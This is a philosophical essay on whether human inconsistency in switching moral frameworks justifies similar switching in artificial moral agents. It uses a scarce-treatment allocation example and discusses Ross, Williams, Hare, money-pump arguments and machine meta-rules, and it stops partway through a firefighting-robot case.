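# Does human moral inconsistency justify inconsistency in artificial moral agents?

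## The argument from human inconsistency and its premises

Machine ethics studies how machines ought to treat people and how to build machines that do so. One of its open questions is whether a machine that makes moral decisions must reason in the same way every time. People seem to judge some cases by consequences, others by duties and others by character, and this works well enough for them. The argument from human inconsistency concludes from this that it is acceptable for a machine to do the same.

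A clinician has one course of a scarce treatment to give out each day. On Monday she ranks her patients by expected benefit, because she thinks the treatment should do as much good as it can. On Tuesday she ranks a new group by how long they have waited, because she thinks those who have waited longest have a claim on her. If a health ministry installed a single software system to rank patients for every hospital in the country, would it be permissible for the system to switch criteria from one day to the next, as she did?

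The clinician's behaviour is odd because her choice of criterion seems to depend on the day of the week, not because she uses more than one. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, evaluated eight simple principles in four categories: treating people equally, favouring the worst-off, maximising total benefits, and promoting and rewarding social usefulness. They concluded that no single principle covers every morally relevant consideration, so an allocation system has to combine several.

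### Three moral frameworks and an artificial moral agent

A moral framework is a general account of what makes acts right. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being for everyone it affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a classic utilitarian denies that a past promise bears directly on what to do now; breaking it is wrong because of how that will affect people later. Time already spent on a waiting list is also a fact about the past, so on this view it doesn't bear directly on what to do now either.

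Deontologists judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar forms of deontology hold that some choices are wrong however good their effects. On this view, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient for organs that would save five others.

Virtue ethicists begin with character, and ask whether an act is honest, just or kind. They also emphasise practical wisdom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes as including the capacity to see that some features of a situation matter more than others, or are the only ones that matter. A virtue ethicist could see good judgement in the clinician's decisions on the two days, provided the patients really called for different treatment.

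The three frameworks often agree on the verdict but differ over the reason. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes a woman who steps in when teenagers harass an old man on the subway. A consequentialist, such as a utilitarian, approves because the pain she spared him outweighed the amusement she denied the teenagers. A deontologist approves because she kept a duty to help people in distress, and a virtue ethicist because she showed benevolence and courage. Each framework can also accommodate the others' concerns. For example, a utilitarian can defend a waiting list by arguing that orderly queues do more good in the long run. So a person can change criteria without changing frameworks, and the clinician counts as changing frameworks only because of the reasons she has on each day.

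An artificial moral agent is a software system or robot that selects among actions partly on moral grounds. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious or that anyone could sensibly blame it. Tolmeijer and colleagues avoid the term because philosophers dispute what an agent is, but they report a scale from the philosopher James Moor. An assembly-line robot that takes someone's job has only an ethical impact. An autopilot is implicitly ethical because its designers built it for safety. An explicit ethical agent uses moral premises to reach its decisions, and a full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, which so far only humans are thought to do. The national ranking system is an explicit ethical agent if its designers wrote benefit or waiting time into it as grounds for priority.

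### Four things called inconsistency

The word "inconsistency" covers several kinds of conduct, and the argument looks better or worse depending on which one a reader has in mind.

Verdict inconsistency means giving opposite verdicts on cases that do not differ in any morally relevant way. Suppose that on Monday Ana would gain six years of life from the treatment and has waited two months, while Ben would gain two years and has waited nine months. The clinician goes by benefit and treats Ana. On Tuesday Carla's figures match Ana's and Dev's match Ben's, but the clinician goes by waiting time and treats Dev. Carla has a complaint, and it is hard to see how the clinician could justify the decision to her.

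Framework switching means judging one case by one moral framework and another case by a different one. The clinician did this too, but it is separate from the conflict between her verdicts. If Carla had waited ten months instead of two, ranking by waiting time would put her first, and so would ranking by benefit. The clinician would still have switched frameworks, but her two verdicts would no longer conflict.

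She was lucky there, but she could switch criteria in a way that does not depend on luck. The American Medical Association (2022) comes close to describing this in its ethical guidance on scarce resources. When patients differ very substantially, priority goes first to those whom treatment will save from premature death or extremely poor outcomes, and then to those who will gain most in quality of life. When they do not, the guidance calls for an objective, flexible and transparent mechanism, which we can assume is the waiting list. Ana's six years against Ben's two is a large difference, so on Monday the clinician goes by benefit. If Tuesday's two patients would each gain about six years, she goes by the list. She has changed criterion overnight, but she would have ranked Tuesday's patients the same way on Monday.

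If the choice of framework depends only on morally relevant features of the case, two cases alike in those features get the same framework and so the same verdict. A fixed rule for choosing the framework is a meta-rule. Switching between frameworks leads to inconsistent verdicts only when something morally irrelevant, such as the weekday or the clinician's mood, affects the choice, and only in cases where the frameworks give different verdicts.

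A remaining difficulty is that the frameworks differ on which features are relevant. A classic utilitarian would treat two patients with equal prospects as alike even if one has waited longer, setting aside the side effects of queue-jumping, while a deontologist who thinks waiting creates a claim would not. The charitable approach is to count a feature as relevant if it is relevant under any of the frameworks being considered. This makes verdict inconsistency harder to establish, but Carla's complaint still holds because she matched Ana on every figure.

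*Pandemic Justice*, an essay published by Bioethics Today, makes much the same distinction. Nobody objects that cinema seats go to whoever comes first while places on an Olympic team go to the likeliest medallists. Within one kind of allocation, however, equality requires applying the same principle or principles to every decision. The clinician's weekday habit doesn't meet this requirement, but the two-step rule does, because the same rule applies to all her patients.

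Passing it does not make a ranking just. The University of Washington's *Resource Allocation* describes a committee that the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center appointed in 1962 to choose who would get dialysis. The committee first considered likelihood of medical benefit. That left more patients than the machines could treat, so it turned to "social worth" and ended up favouring popular people over unpopular ones and churchgoers over the unreligious. This too was a ranking in two steps. The fault lay in the second criterion, which the American Medical Association's guidance now explicitly rules out, and a committee that had used social worth from the start would have done no better.

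Failing to act on one's stated principles is a different kind of inconsistency. The clinician says she ranks patients by benefit, then moves a friend up the list. Her principles may be coherent even though she doesn't follow them. Hardly anyone would cite this failing as a model for machines, though it is probably what most people picture when they hear that humans are morally inconsistent.

Finally, people change their minds over time. If the clinician decides on Monday night that benefit was the wrong criterion, she will rank by waiting time from then on and think that Ben should have been treated. Someone who switches frameworks, by contrast, stands by both days' decisions. In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) propose a design that would let one machine use any of several theories. They assert that people's moral values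 rarely change. They also warn against "moral chameleonism", the habit of frequently changing one's outlook to suit the situation, and advise designers to make changing theories difficult. If they are right about people, changes of mind are rare, but people may still switch frameworks often, because someone with settled values can apply different ones to different cases.

Researchers studying language models, the AI systems that produce text, have also had to distinguish between kinds of inconsistency. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, look for contradictions only among answers given under one framework, so that ordinary disagreement between frameworks does not count as a fault. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, in *Position*, a 2026 paper on whether such models should be morally consistent, distinguish six notions of moral consistency. They argue that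 inconsistency of each kind is justified and even desirable in some cases, provided that recognisable moral or contextual reasons support it and are made transparent. A clinician can meet that condition by following the two-step rule, but not by citing the day of the week.

### Three premises and a conclusion

With framework switching as its subject, the argument runs as follows.

1. People commonly switch between moral frameworks (the switching premise).
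2. This switching does no serious harm (the harmlessness premise).
3. Machines need not meet a moral standard that people do not meet (the same-standard premise).
4. Therefore, artificial moral agents may switch between moral frameworks.

Taken literally, the other premises already imply the conclusion without the harmlessness premise. If people do not keep to one framework, and machines need not meet a standard that people do not meet, then machines need not keep to one framework. But the same reasoning would permit a machine to lie to patients, since people commonly lie. The harmlessness premise is meant to block this. It lets the argument use a narrower, more believable same-standard premise, that machines need not meet a standard when people's failure to meet it causes no serious harm.

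Even the smaller version of the argument requires substantial assumptions. The harmlessness premise concerns switching by people. Someone can accept that the clinician's habits do little harm but deny that the same habits would do as little harm in the national ranking system. They would then be disputing the same-standard premise. The ranking system makes what might be called a societal decision, a policy applied to so many cases that it affects a large part of a population. The effects of one clinician's habits on a ward don't establish what would happen at that scale.

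The conclusion also permits only framework switching, not opposite verdicts on like cases. Anyone defending such verdicts would need a parallel argument, with evidence that people treat like cases differently and that this does no serious harm either.

Different kinds of evidence bear on each premise. Psychologists can test the switching premise by giving the same people many cases and recording their verdicts and reasons. The reasons matter because verdicts alone don't show whether a person has switched frameworks. Someone who answers the same case in opposite ways on two occasions may have been careless, and someone who attends to outcomes in one case and to rules in another may have a single framework that calls for both.

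The natural evidence for testing the harmlessness premise comes from courts and public agencies. They decide large numbers of similar cases, so researchers can study how far the result depended on who happened to decide, and what harm that did to the people concerned. Verdicts are easier to identify in these records than frameworks, so any harm found counts directly against verdict inconsistency, but counts against switching frameworks only if switching caused it. The premise is also limited to harm, and a deontologist may reply that the clinician wronged Carla even if the total of good and bad came out the same.

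The same-standard premise is a claim about what people may demand of machines, so no measurement could establish it, and it has to be supported mostly by argument. Surveys can show what the public does demand, which matters for whether people will accept a system, but a majority can be mistaken. Tests of language models and analysis of large-scale decisions bear on the more tractable question of whether switching by machines resembles switching by people closely enough for the comparison to hold.

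### The same standard and the demand for consistency

Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues state the same-standard premise plainly in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks* (2018). They considered whether anyone can prove that a machine that learns its morals from data will do nothing wrong, and thought this too much to ask. They reasoned that because humans are the only autonomous moral agents available for comparison, a machine should not have to meet "any standards that humans may not meet themselves". In their view, it is enough for machines to do at least as well as people, as with self-driving cars.

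The same section of the paper then lists four qualities that a machine must have to be a proper moral agent. Robustness means it can change its principles when it moves to another society or when its own society changes. Universality means its principles apply to every member of that society, and simplicity means it works with as few firm principles as possible. Consistency means whatever principles it learns must at least be internally consistent.

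These claims appear to conflict. If people's principles are not internally consistent, then people do not meet the standard of consistency, and under the paper's own rule machines should not have to meet it either.

Shaw and colleagues appeal to human inconsistency when they propose a consistency checker for neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most machine learning. The checker treats the network's inputs as simple statements, assigns each node the logical sentence that fits it best, and looks for a contradiction among the sentences. When it finds one, the machine must change or discard one of the conflicting principles. Running the check after every update would take too much computation, but Shaw and colleagues don't require the machine to be perfectly consistent. They argue that society doesn't demand perfect consistency of people either, and expects them only to re-evaluate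 their principles once they find an inconsistency.

So the requirement becomes a duty of repair rather than a condition the machine must always be in, and on that reading the two halves of the paper are compatible. But "standard" can then mean either what people actually achieve or what others hold them to. The duty of repair is a standard in the second sense, and plenty of people presumably neglect it. The argument from human inconsistency depends on the first sense, because the switching premise is only about what people do. The fact that people commonly switch frameworks does not show that anyone has excused them for it, just as the frequency of broken promises does not show that promises may be broken. A defender therefore has to argue that people are rightly excused, and harmlessness is the obvious reason to give.

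It is also doubtful that the checker would catch much. Two principles, "always rank by benefit" and "always rank by waiting time", contradict each other over Ana and Ben, so the machine would have to revise one. But "rank by benefit on Mondays and by waiting time on Tuesdays" contains no contradiction, so a logically consistent machine could still act in the way that made the clinician look arbitrary. Shaw and colleagues worry about a similar case, a machine with a long list of principles that are consistent and universal but still arbitrary, and they added simplicity to guard against it. Simplicity counts against the weekday clause, but it also counts somewhat against the two-step rule, so it is not enough by itself to distinguish a good reason for switching from a bad one.

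Their standard also requires only that a population of machines largely abide by its society's moral laws, not that every machine behave ideally for its community. Among thousands of clinicians, one who ranks badly is an exception in a population that mostly ranks well. A single national ranking system is the only member of its population, so if it ranks badly, it cannot be treated as an exception.

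## Philosophical arguments: whether changing moral frameworks is a fault

Even if nobody blames a clinician for ranking patients by benefit on Monday and by waiting time on Tuesday, she may have been wrong to do it, because people forgive things they still think are wrong.

### Excuses and justifications

A justification shows that an act was permissible in the circumstances, while an excuse concedes that the person should have acted differently but gives a reason not to blame her. If the clinician used waiting time on Tuesday because both patients would benefit about equally, she has a justification. If she used it because she was fourteen hours into a shift and had forgotten Monday's criterion, she has an excuse, so she can apologize to Carla but can't justify the decision to her.

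In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross imagined someone who acts on partial knowledge but would see, with perfect knowledge, that a different act was his duty. Ross thought this person should say that the other act was the right one, and could add that he was not to blame for what he did. Ross pointed out that adding this shifts the question from what is right to what is morally good, so it doesn't make his act right.

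Human limits mostly excuse arbitrary switching between moral criteria rather than justify it. People forget what they decided last week, get tired, and often have minutes to make a decision that deserves hours. These limits make switching hard to avoid, but they don't make it a good way to treat patients. The excuse also applies only to those who have the limits, and a ranking system that stores every past case still has a record of the criterion it used earlier. Hardly anyone would blame the system itself. Patients could blame its designers, but the designers had months to choose a criterion, so they can't use fatigue or lack of time as an excuse.

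A defender of inconsistency might reply that some human limits remove a duty rather than just excuse people for failing in it. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so if people cannot keep to one framework, they have no duty to do so. But the clinician could have written her criterion on a card to help her keep to it. And even if the duty lapses for people who can't fulfil it, it may still apply to a machine that is able to keep to one framework.

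Uncertainty about morality is a harder case. The clinician may not know whether benefit or waiting time matters more, and being well rested would not resolve her uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) focus on how people ought to act when they are uncertain in this way, and say little about whether moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing. A good answer to their question would justify the choices that follow from it, rather than excuse them. Machines could use it too, since their designers are presumably no more certain about ethics than anyone else.

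The argument from human inconsistency therefore needs a justification for switching between moral frameworks. The obvious source is the work of philosophers who deny that moral conflict is a sign of irrationality.

### Conflict without irrationality

The influential philosopher Bernard Williams thought ethical life "too untidy" for any systematic theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) puts it. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), he compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. He focused on cases where someone ought to do each of two things but cannot do both.

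On Monday the clinician ought to treat Ana, who would gain more, and also ought to treat Ben, who has waited longer, but she has one course of treatment. These obligations conflict only because of the shortage. With two courses, she could meet both. Williams set aside principles that could not be satisfied together in any conceivable world, such as those of a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports as such and also ought to go foxhunting.

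In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) explains how even an ordinary conflict seems to produce a contradiction. In the clinician's case, the reasoning is as follows.

1. She ought to treat Ana.
2. She ought to treat Ben.
3. She cannot treat both.
4. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both (the agglomeration principle).
5. If she cannot do something, it is not the case that she ought to do it ("ought" implies "can").

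Lines 1, 2 and 4 imply that she ought to treat both patients, while lines 3 and 5 imply that she has no such obligation. Williams rejected line 4, observing that a person who understands such a conflict thinks she ought to do each of the two things, but not that she ought to do both.

Beirlaen agrees about the conflict but thinks Williams gave up too much. Suppose Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. Clearly he ought to perform alternative service, but deriving this in standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, requires combining his two obligations. Beirlaen would combine obligations only when the person can fulfil them together. This allows the conclusion about Smith but avoids a contradiction in the clinician's case, where the obligations can't be fulfilled together.

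Rejecting agglomeration doesn't fully solve Williams's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* derives a contradiction without it. Treating Ben necessarily means not treating Ana. If whatever an obligatory act necessarily brings about is also obligatory, the clinician ought not to treat Ana. Treating Ana is then both obligatory and forbidden, which standard deontic logic rules out. Anyone who believes in genuine dilemmas has to reject one of these two principles, and both look more secure than agglomeration.

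Ruth Barcan Marcus defended moral conflict in a different way in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). McConnell explains in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (1988) that Marcus modelled her definition of consistent rules on the classical definition for sentences. A set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Always treat whoever would gain most" and "always treat whoever has waited longest" pass this test, because a clinician could obey both in a world where the patients who have waited longest always stand to gain most. The rules conflict over Ana and Ben only because, in this world, one of them has waited longer and the other would gain more.

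McConnell accepts the definition but says it is no comfort to someone facing a dilemma. A defence lawyer has to keep her client's confidences and also has to tell the court if the client commits perjury. She could do both in a world where clients never lied under oath, but that doesn't help her decide what to do in this one. McConnell suggests that philosophers who want to exclude dilemmas are seeking a theory that never recommends incompatible actions and never leaves a person without guidance, which is different from seeking consistency.

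The weekday rule also passes Marcus's test, since a clinician can obey it every week in this world. Williams and Marcus give good reasons to think that someone can have conflicting obligations without having incoherent principles, but those reasons don't support settling the same conflict in opposite ways on successive days.

Both also appealed to guilt. The clinician will feel bad about whichever patient she does not treat, and it seems right that she should. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, she does wrong either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that regret may be all that is appropriate. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will regret the pain without believing she has done wrong. On either account, the clinician may owe Ben something for passing him over, perhaps a higher place on Tuesday's list. But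 that gives her no reason to prefer Dev to Carla, because she did not pass Dev over on Monday.

Keeping to one framework can also give people obligations that they can't all meet, which is a problem for critics of switching. McConnell describes two parents who have each promised a daughter the same doll, when the only shop that sells it has one left. Neither parent knows about the other. Each would foreseeably do the most good by buying the doll, so a utilitarian who judges acts by their foreseeable consequences must say that both ought to buy it, even though only one can.

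### Several duties in one theory

Ross had a different explanation of why people attend to consequences in one case and to promises in another. He thought there were several basic kinds of duty, which he called prima facie duties. His list, which he did not claim was complete, included keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning services, distributing happiness according to merit, doing good, improving oneself and not injuring others. An act of one of these kinds is a person's actual duty unless another morally significant feature of the act outweighs it.

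Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if doing so lets him prevent a serious accident. A utilitarian would say this is because breaking it does more good, but Ross thought it was because relieving distress is the more pressing duty in the circumstances. To separate the two explanations, he imagined that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. On the utilitarian view, the promise should be broken for one extra unit, but Ross thought only a much greater difference could justify breaking it.

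A follower of Ross will look like a utilitarian at the scene of an accident and like a deontologist when little is at stake. This poses a difficulty for the premise that people switch between moral frameworks, since she holds one theory throughout, and all the duties on Ross's list count in both cases.

In the clinic, Ana's larger gain falls under the duty to do good. Ben's nine months might fall under promise-keeping, if the hospital implicitly promised to treat patients in order. Ross offered no rule for weighing these duties. He compared the final judgement to judging that a poem is beautiful on the whole, which nobody deduces from its particular beauties and defects. He said that anyone who makes the final judgement about duties takes a moral risk.

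However, Ross also held that whether an act is a person's actual duty depends on the act's whole nature. If treating Ana on Monday and treating Carla on Tuesday are alike in every way that matters, either both are duties or neither is. So the clinician who treats Ana and then Dev probably made a mistake on one of the two days, even if she never finds out which.

The clinician has made no mistake if the reasons for treating each patient were tied. If four extra years of life exactly balance seven extra months of waiting, she may treat either patient on either day. Philosophers who reject genuine dilemmas similarly say that a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people ought to save one or the other, and does no wrong whichever she picks. A tie would therefore justify opposite verdicts on like cases. But exact ties are presumably rare, and a clinician who decides by the day of the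 week hasn't checked for one.

### Whether moral truths form a system

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that truths about value may not fit together the way facts about the world do. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, so someone who forgot one of these facts could recover it from the other. Queloz draws on a pluralist tradition, including Williams and Isaiah Berlin, which holds that values such as honesty and kindness are distinct, sometimes conflict, and often have no common unit of measurement.

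On this view, conflicts of value differ from conflicts of belief. Someone whose beliefs about geography conflict should conclude that she has made a mistake somewhere, but she may have made no mistake when honesty conflicts with kindness. She has to judge which value matters more in the situation, and she still regrets overruling the other.

Queloz argues that a sensible person's moral verdicts may not all fit a single theory, and that forcing them to fit distorts them. He criticises on these grounds a project that extracted moral requirements from a language model and filtered them for consistency. By contrast, the psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Queloz quotes, thinks people have to make their values clear and consistent before they put them into machines. Greene favours utilitarianism partly because it offers a unified way of weighing values.

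Queloz draws a conclusion from pluralism that does not help the case for machines switching between moral frameworks, although pluralism might seem to support such switching. He thinks people can have good reasons for judging one value more important than another, even without a formula, but that the person who will act on the judgement must make it. For example, someone torn between a career in philosophy and one in consulting must decide what matters more to her, and no adviser can do this for her. He argues that the less systematic moral truth is, the less people can rely on AI to deliberate for them.

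The career example also differs from the clinic because a person may settle her own career by what she cares about most. Carla and Dev have no reason to accept that their treatment depends on what the clinician happened to find most important that morning. Pluralism helps explain why the clinician finds the decision hard, but she still owes both patients a reason for her choice.

### Like cases and like verdicts

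Carla's complaint has a long history in philosophy. Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), held that people should act only on principles that they could also will to be laws for everyone. R. M. Hare, in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), held a related view that anyone who says a person ought to do something must say the same about every case with exactly the same universal properties, meaning those that a speaker can describe without referring to particular individuals. Philosophers call this requirement universalizability. Ronald Dworkin's demand that the law treat citizens according to one coherent set of principles is a similar requirement for law.

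Hare thought that someone who violates the requirement makes a logical mistake, because she misuses the word "ought". In his example, a man wants to send his debtor to prison but owes money to a third person himself. If the man says he ought to imprison his debtor for not paying, he has to accept that his own creditor ought to imprison him in the same circumstances. Most people in his position would withdraw the first claim.

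The clinician is in a similar position. If she says that Ana ought to get the treatment because she would gain six years to Ben's two, despite the difference in waiting time, she has to say the same about Carla. This requirement applies to her verdicts, not her frameworks, so she can meet it by following the two-step rule, which goes by benefit when the difference in benefit is large and by waiting time otherwise.

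It is less clear what universalizability implies about the weekday rule. The rule mentions no particular patient, and the clinician could consistently want every clinician in the country to follow it, so it may well pass on a purely formal reading. Hare would also have asked her to imagine herself in each patient's position. If she were Carla, she would want to know what Tuesday had to do with her treatment, and the clinician has no answer. But this objection to using the weekday relies on a view about which features matter to the people affected, and consistency alone doesn't supply that view.

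Queloz, following Williams, denies that what one person should do is always what anyone should do in the same situation. This challenges universalizability, but it mainly helps defend inconsistency between decisions made by different people. Ana and Carla had the same clinician, and under a national ranking system every patient in the country would have the same decision-maker.

### Paying to return to the starting point

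The argument from sequences of choices is meant to show that someone who switches frameworks can do badly by the standards of every framework she uses. Suppose a hospital can organise its waiting list in two ways, X and Y, and changing from one to the other costs 1 unit of money. On theory A, X has a value of 5 and Y has a value of 10. On theory B, these values are reversed. Both theories count each unit of money as worth 1. A manager starts with X and follows theory A first, then theory B.

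| Stage | What the manager has | Value on theory A | Value on theory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | X | 5 | 10 |
| After paying 1 while following A | Y minus 1 | 9 | 4 |
| After paying 1 while following B | X minus 2 | 3 | 8 |

Each payment improved her position according to the theory she was following at the time. The first took her from 5 to 9 and the second from 4 to 8. But both theories rank X minus 2 below X, and she could have kept X by doing nothing. Ten of these round trips would cost her 20.

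Decision theorists call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with a dean who offers a new professor three contracts. The professor prefers the junior post to the senior one because it pays much more, but prefers the middle post to the junior one, and the senior post to the middle one, because each is more prestigious for slightly less money. The dean charges $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, the professor is back to the original contract and has lost $60.

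Gustafsson concludes that such preferences are irrational, but his argument doesn't directly apply to framework switching. The professor's preferences are circular and stay the same, while the manager's are orderly at any given time but change between choices. People who sincerely change their minds can lose money in the same way. A couple who move to the country, dislike it and move back will pay for two moves, and we wouldn't call them irrational for that. The manager's loss is harder to defend because she hasn't changed her mind. She stands by both decisions and could have foreseen the second.

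This suggests that she should plan ahead. While following theory A, she predicts that she will later follow theory B and pay to go back to X. If she pays now, she will end up with X minus 2, which theory A values at 3. If she refuses, she will keep X, which theory A values at 5. So she refuses and loses nothing. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard money pump, but he constructs an "upfront money pump" in which an agent with foresight pays at the first step.

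Something similar can happen to the manager. Suppose she starts with Y, and someone offers to lock the arrangement for a fee of 1 so she can't change it later. She predicts that without the lock she will follow theory B and pay 1 to move to X. She now follows theory A, which values Y minus 1 at 9 and X minus 1 at 4, so she buys the lock. Yet both theories rank Y minus 1 below Y, which she could have kept by refusing both offers. Planning ahead also works only if she knows when she will switch theories, which is easy if the switch depends on the day of the week but much harder if it depends on her mood.

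She could avoid paying for a lock by deciding at the start to keep Y and sticking to that decision. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of this approach, known as resolute choice, and argues that none is a plausible reply to money pumps. In one version, people follow their plan even when they would prefer not to, so the manager would refuse an exchange that is better according to the theory she is supposed to be following. This may be easier for machines than for people, since designers can build the plan into the software. But a machine that keeps to its plan regardless of theory B is no longer really following theory B.

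The most successful reply is to weigh the theories together. If the manager gives theory A a weight of 0.7 and theory B a weight of 0.3, X scores 6.5 and Y scores 8.5. Starting from X, she pays 1 to move to Y, which leaves her with 7.5. She then stays, because paying to go back would leave her with 4.5. As long as her weights don't change, nobody can get her to pay to move from X to Y and back again. This is a simple case of credence-weighted choice, which MacAskill and colleagues defend in a more general form. The method requires values that can be compared across theories, and a deontologist may deny that a broken promise can be given a number. It also gives up framework switching, because the manager now uses both theories every time.

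An obvious objection to the argument is that hospitals don't trade treatments back and forth. The clinician can't take back Monday's treatment, so nobody can use her as a money pump. But she can still do badly by both standards, as an example with four new patients shows.

| Day | Patient | Years of life gained | Months waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ed | 3 | 1 |
| Monday | Fay | 2 | 12 |
| Tuesday | Gus | 10 | 5 |
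| Tuesday | Hana | 1 | 6 |

The clinician goes by benefit on Monday and waiting time on Tuesday, so she treats Ed and Hana, who together gain 4 years and had waited 7 months. Under the two-step rule, she would go by waiting time on Monday, when the difference in benefit is small, and by benefit on Tuesday, when it is large. She would then treat Fay and Gus, who together gain 12 years and had waited 17 months, which is better by both standards.

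The two-step rule also compares well with never switching, because it comes close to the best result on both benefit and waiting time. If she always went by benefit, her patients would gain 13 years but would have waited only 6 months. If she always went by waiting time, they would have waited 18 months but would gain only 3 years.

The rule does well with these figures, but others would give a less dramatic result. With Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, the weekday habit gives a middling result on both measures. A deontologist may also refuse to add together different patients' months of waiting. Even so, the example suggests that the trouble with the clinician's habit is its timing, because she used each criterion, benefit and waiting time, on the day when it mattered least.

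### Hare's two levels

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare thought that people should alternate between two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, they follow fairly simple principles that they have learned, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they work out what would best satisfy the preferences of everyone affected. They use critical thinking to choose their everyday principles and to decide what to do when those principles conflict. Because critical thinking is utilitarian, the ultimate reason for following the everyday principles is also utilitarian.

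To explain why people need both levels, Hare described two imaginary extremes. An "archangel" has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, with no human weaknesses, so it can think critically about everything. A "prole" has those weaknesses to an extreme degree, so it has to rely on intuitions and sound principles. Hare thought that everyone has something of both, in proportions that vary between people and over time.

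The clinician could be using one moral framework throughout, even though an observer might classify her as a deontologist on some days and a utilitarian on others. On an ordinary day she would follow the waiting list without calculating, because a busy clinician who recalculates every case will make mistakes and may favour the patients she likes. She would think about the consequences when the hospital revises its policy, or when following the list would shorten someone's life by many years.

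Human limits help to justify her following the list, as well as excusing her, because they are part of the reason it is the best policy available to her. They would not justify the weekday rule, which does nothing to reduce mistakes or favouritism. The justification weakens as the limits do. A machine with complete records and plenty of computing time is closer to the archangel than she is, and needs simple rules less. It might still need some, because its predictions could be wrong and because patients benefit from knowing in advance how a hospital will rank them.

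Critics doubt that anyone can keep the two levels apart. Queloz writes that theories which give everyday values some independence, but ultimately validate them only by their utility, threaten to "unravel under reflection". If the clinician believes that Ben's nine months matter only because orderly queues do good, she may be tempted to skip him whenever she is sure nobody will notice. Hare relied on moral education to prevent this. People who have thoroughly absorbed a principle are reluctant to break it even when they think they have a good reason, and he thought this reluctance was good because they are so often wrong.

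That still leaves open when to move from one level to the other. Hare thought philosophy had no general answer, because it depends on how far people can trust their own thinking and character. The clinician can decide this on the day, but the designers of a national ranking system have to specify in advance when it should stop following the list and start comparing years of life, and their choice will apply in every hospital.

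## Formal models: how a machine can change frameworks by a fixed rule

Designers who want a machine to use more than one moral framework must specify a rule for choosing between them. Computer scientists have proposed several such meta-rules, and some are simple enough to work through by hand. These rules matter to the argument from human inconsistency because designers would not need that argument to defend a machine that changed frameworks by a good rule.

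### A theory chosen by the user

In the simplest design, a person chooses the moral framework. Rautenbach and Keet's version, Genet, is a format for storing a moral theory in a small file that a machine can read. The user picks one of four theories: utilitarianism, Kantianism, egoism (the right act is whichever best serves one's own interests) or a Christian theory based on the Ten Commandments. The machine then uses that theory to reason on the user's behalf.

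One of their test cases is Mia, an alcoholic who depends on a care robot because of an injury. She is very drunk and asks for another drink. If Mia is an egoist, the robot refuses. The drink would please her but harm her body, and her settings tell the robot to ignore requests she makes when she is more than 30% drunk. It estimates that she is 85% drunk. If she is a utilitarian, the robot also refuses, since nobody else is involved. If she is a Kantian, the robot serves her, reasoning that refusing would use her as a mere means to its own goal of healing her. The Ten Commandments don't mention drink, so the Christian theory allows either choice, and the robot follows the manufacturer's settings.

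Mia's Kantian file also contains a 50% limit on drunken requests, which Rautenbach and Keet never apply in their argument. Applying it might well reverse the Kantian answer, so choosing "Kantianism" doesn't by itself determine what the robot will do.

Genet doesn't allow a machine to switch theories while it is running. Changing any setting counts as adopting a new theory, which fits the advice to make such changes difficult and rare. Each robot therefore stays with one framework, but two robots in neighbouring houses may give opposite answers to equally drunk patients. That seems acceptable if each patient chose her own theory, but less so when the decision affects someone else. In another case, a smart home detects a teenage daughter smoking marijuana where it is illegal. It informs the police if the family is utilitarian and her parents if the family is egoist. A national ranking system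 has no single owner whose theory could count for every patient, so its designers need some other basis for choosing one.

### Rules first, consequences second

Some machines apply their frameworks in a fixed order. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of a machine that follows rules and maximises utility only when the rules conflict. Suppose a hospital's rule is to keep its promises, and it has mistakenly promised Monday's treatment to both Ana and Ben. The machine can't keep both promises, so it treats Ana, who would benefit more. If the hospital had promised the treatment only to Ben, the machine would treat him, even though Ana would benefit more. The machine decides by consequences in the first case and by duty in the second, and it would decide the same way for any other patients with the same promises and prospects.

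The order matters a great deal, since a promise to Ben would decide the case even if Ana stood to gain forty years. Designers can reverse the order, as in the two-step rule, but then they have to define a "large" difference in benefit. If they set the limit at three years, waiting time decides the case when the difference is 2.9 years but is irrelevant when it is 3.1.

Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that it is often unclear when a machine should switch from one theory to the other. Many designs use the second theory when the first gives no verdict, but the second may then recommend something the first forbids. If the hospital has promised the treatment to both Ana and Ben and cannot keep both promises, the greatest benefit might come from treating a third patient, to whom it promised nothing. The machine would then break both promises. Designers can prevent this by having the machine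 use the second theory only to choose between Ana and Ben.

### Weighting every theory at once

A machine can also use all its theories in every decision. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) presents a test case in which a small firefighting robot enters a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. It can save only one of two rooms. One holds scarce insulin, enough to treat dozens of diabetics, and the other holds an unconscious patient.

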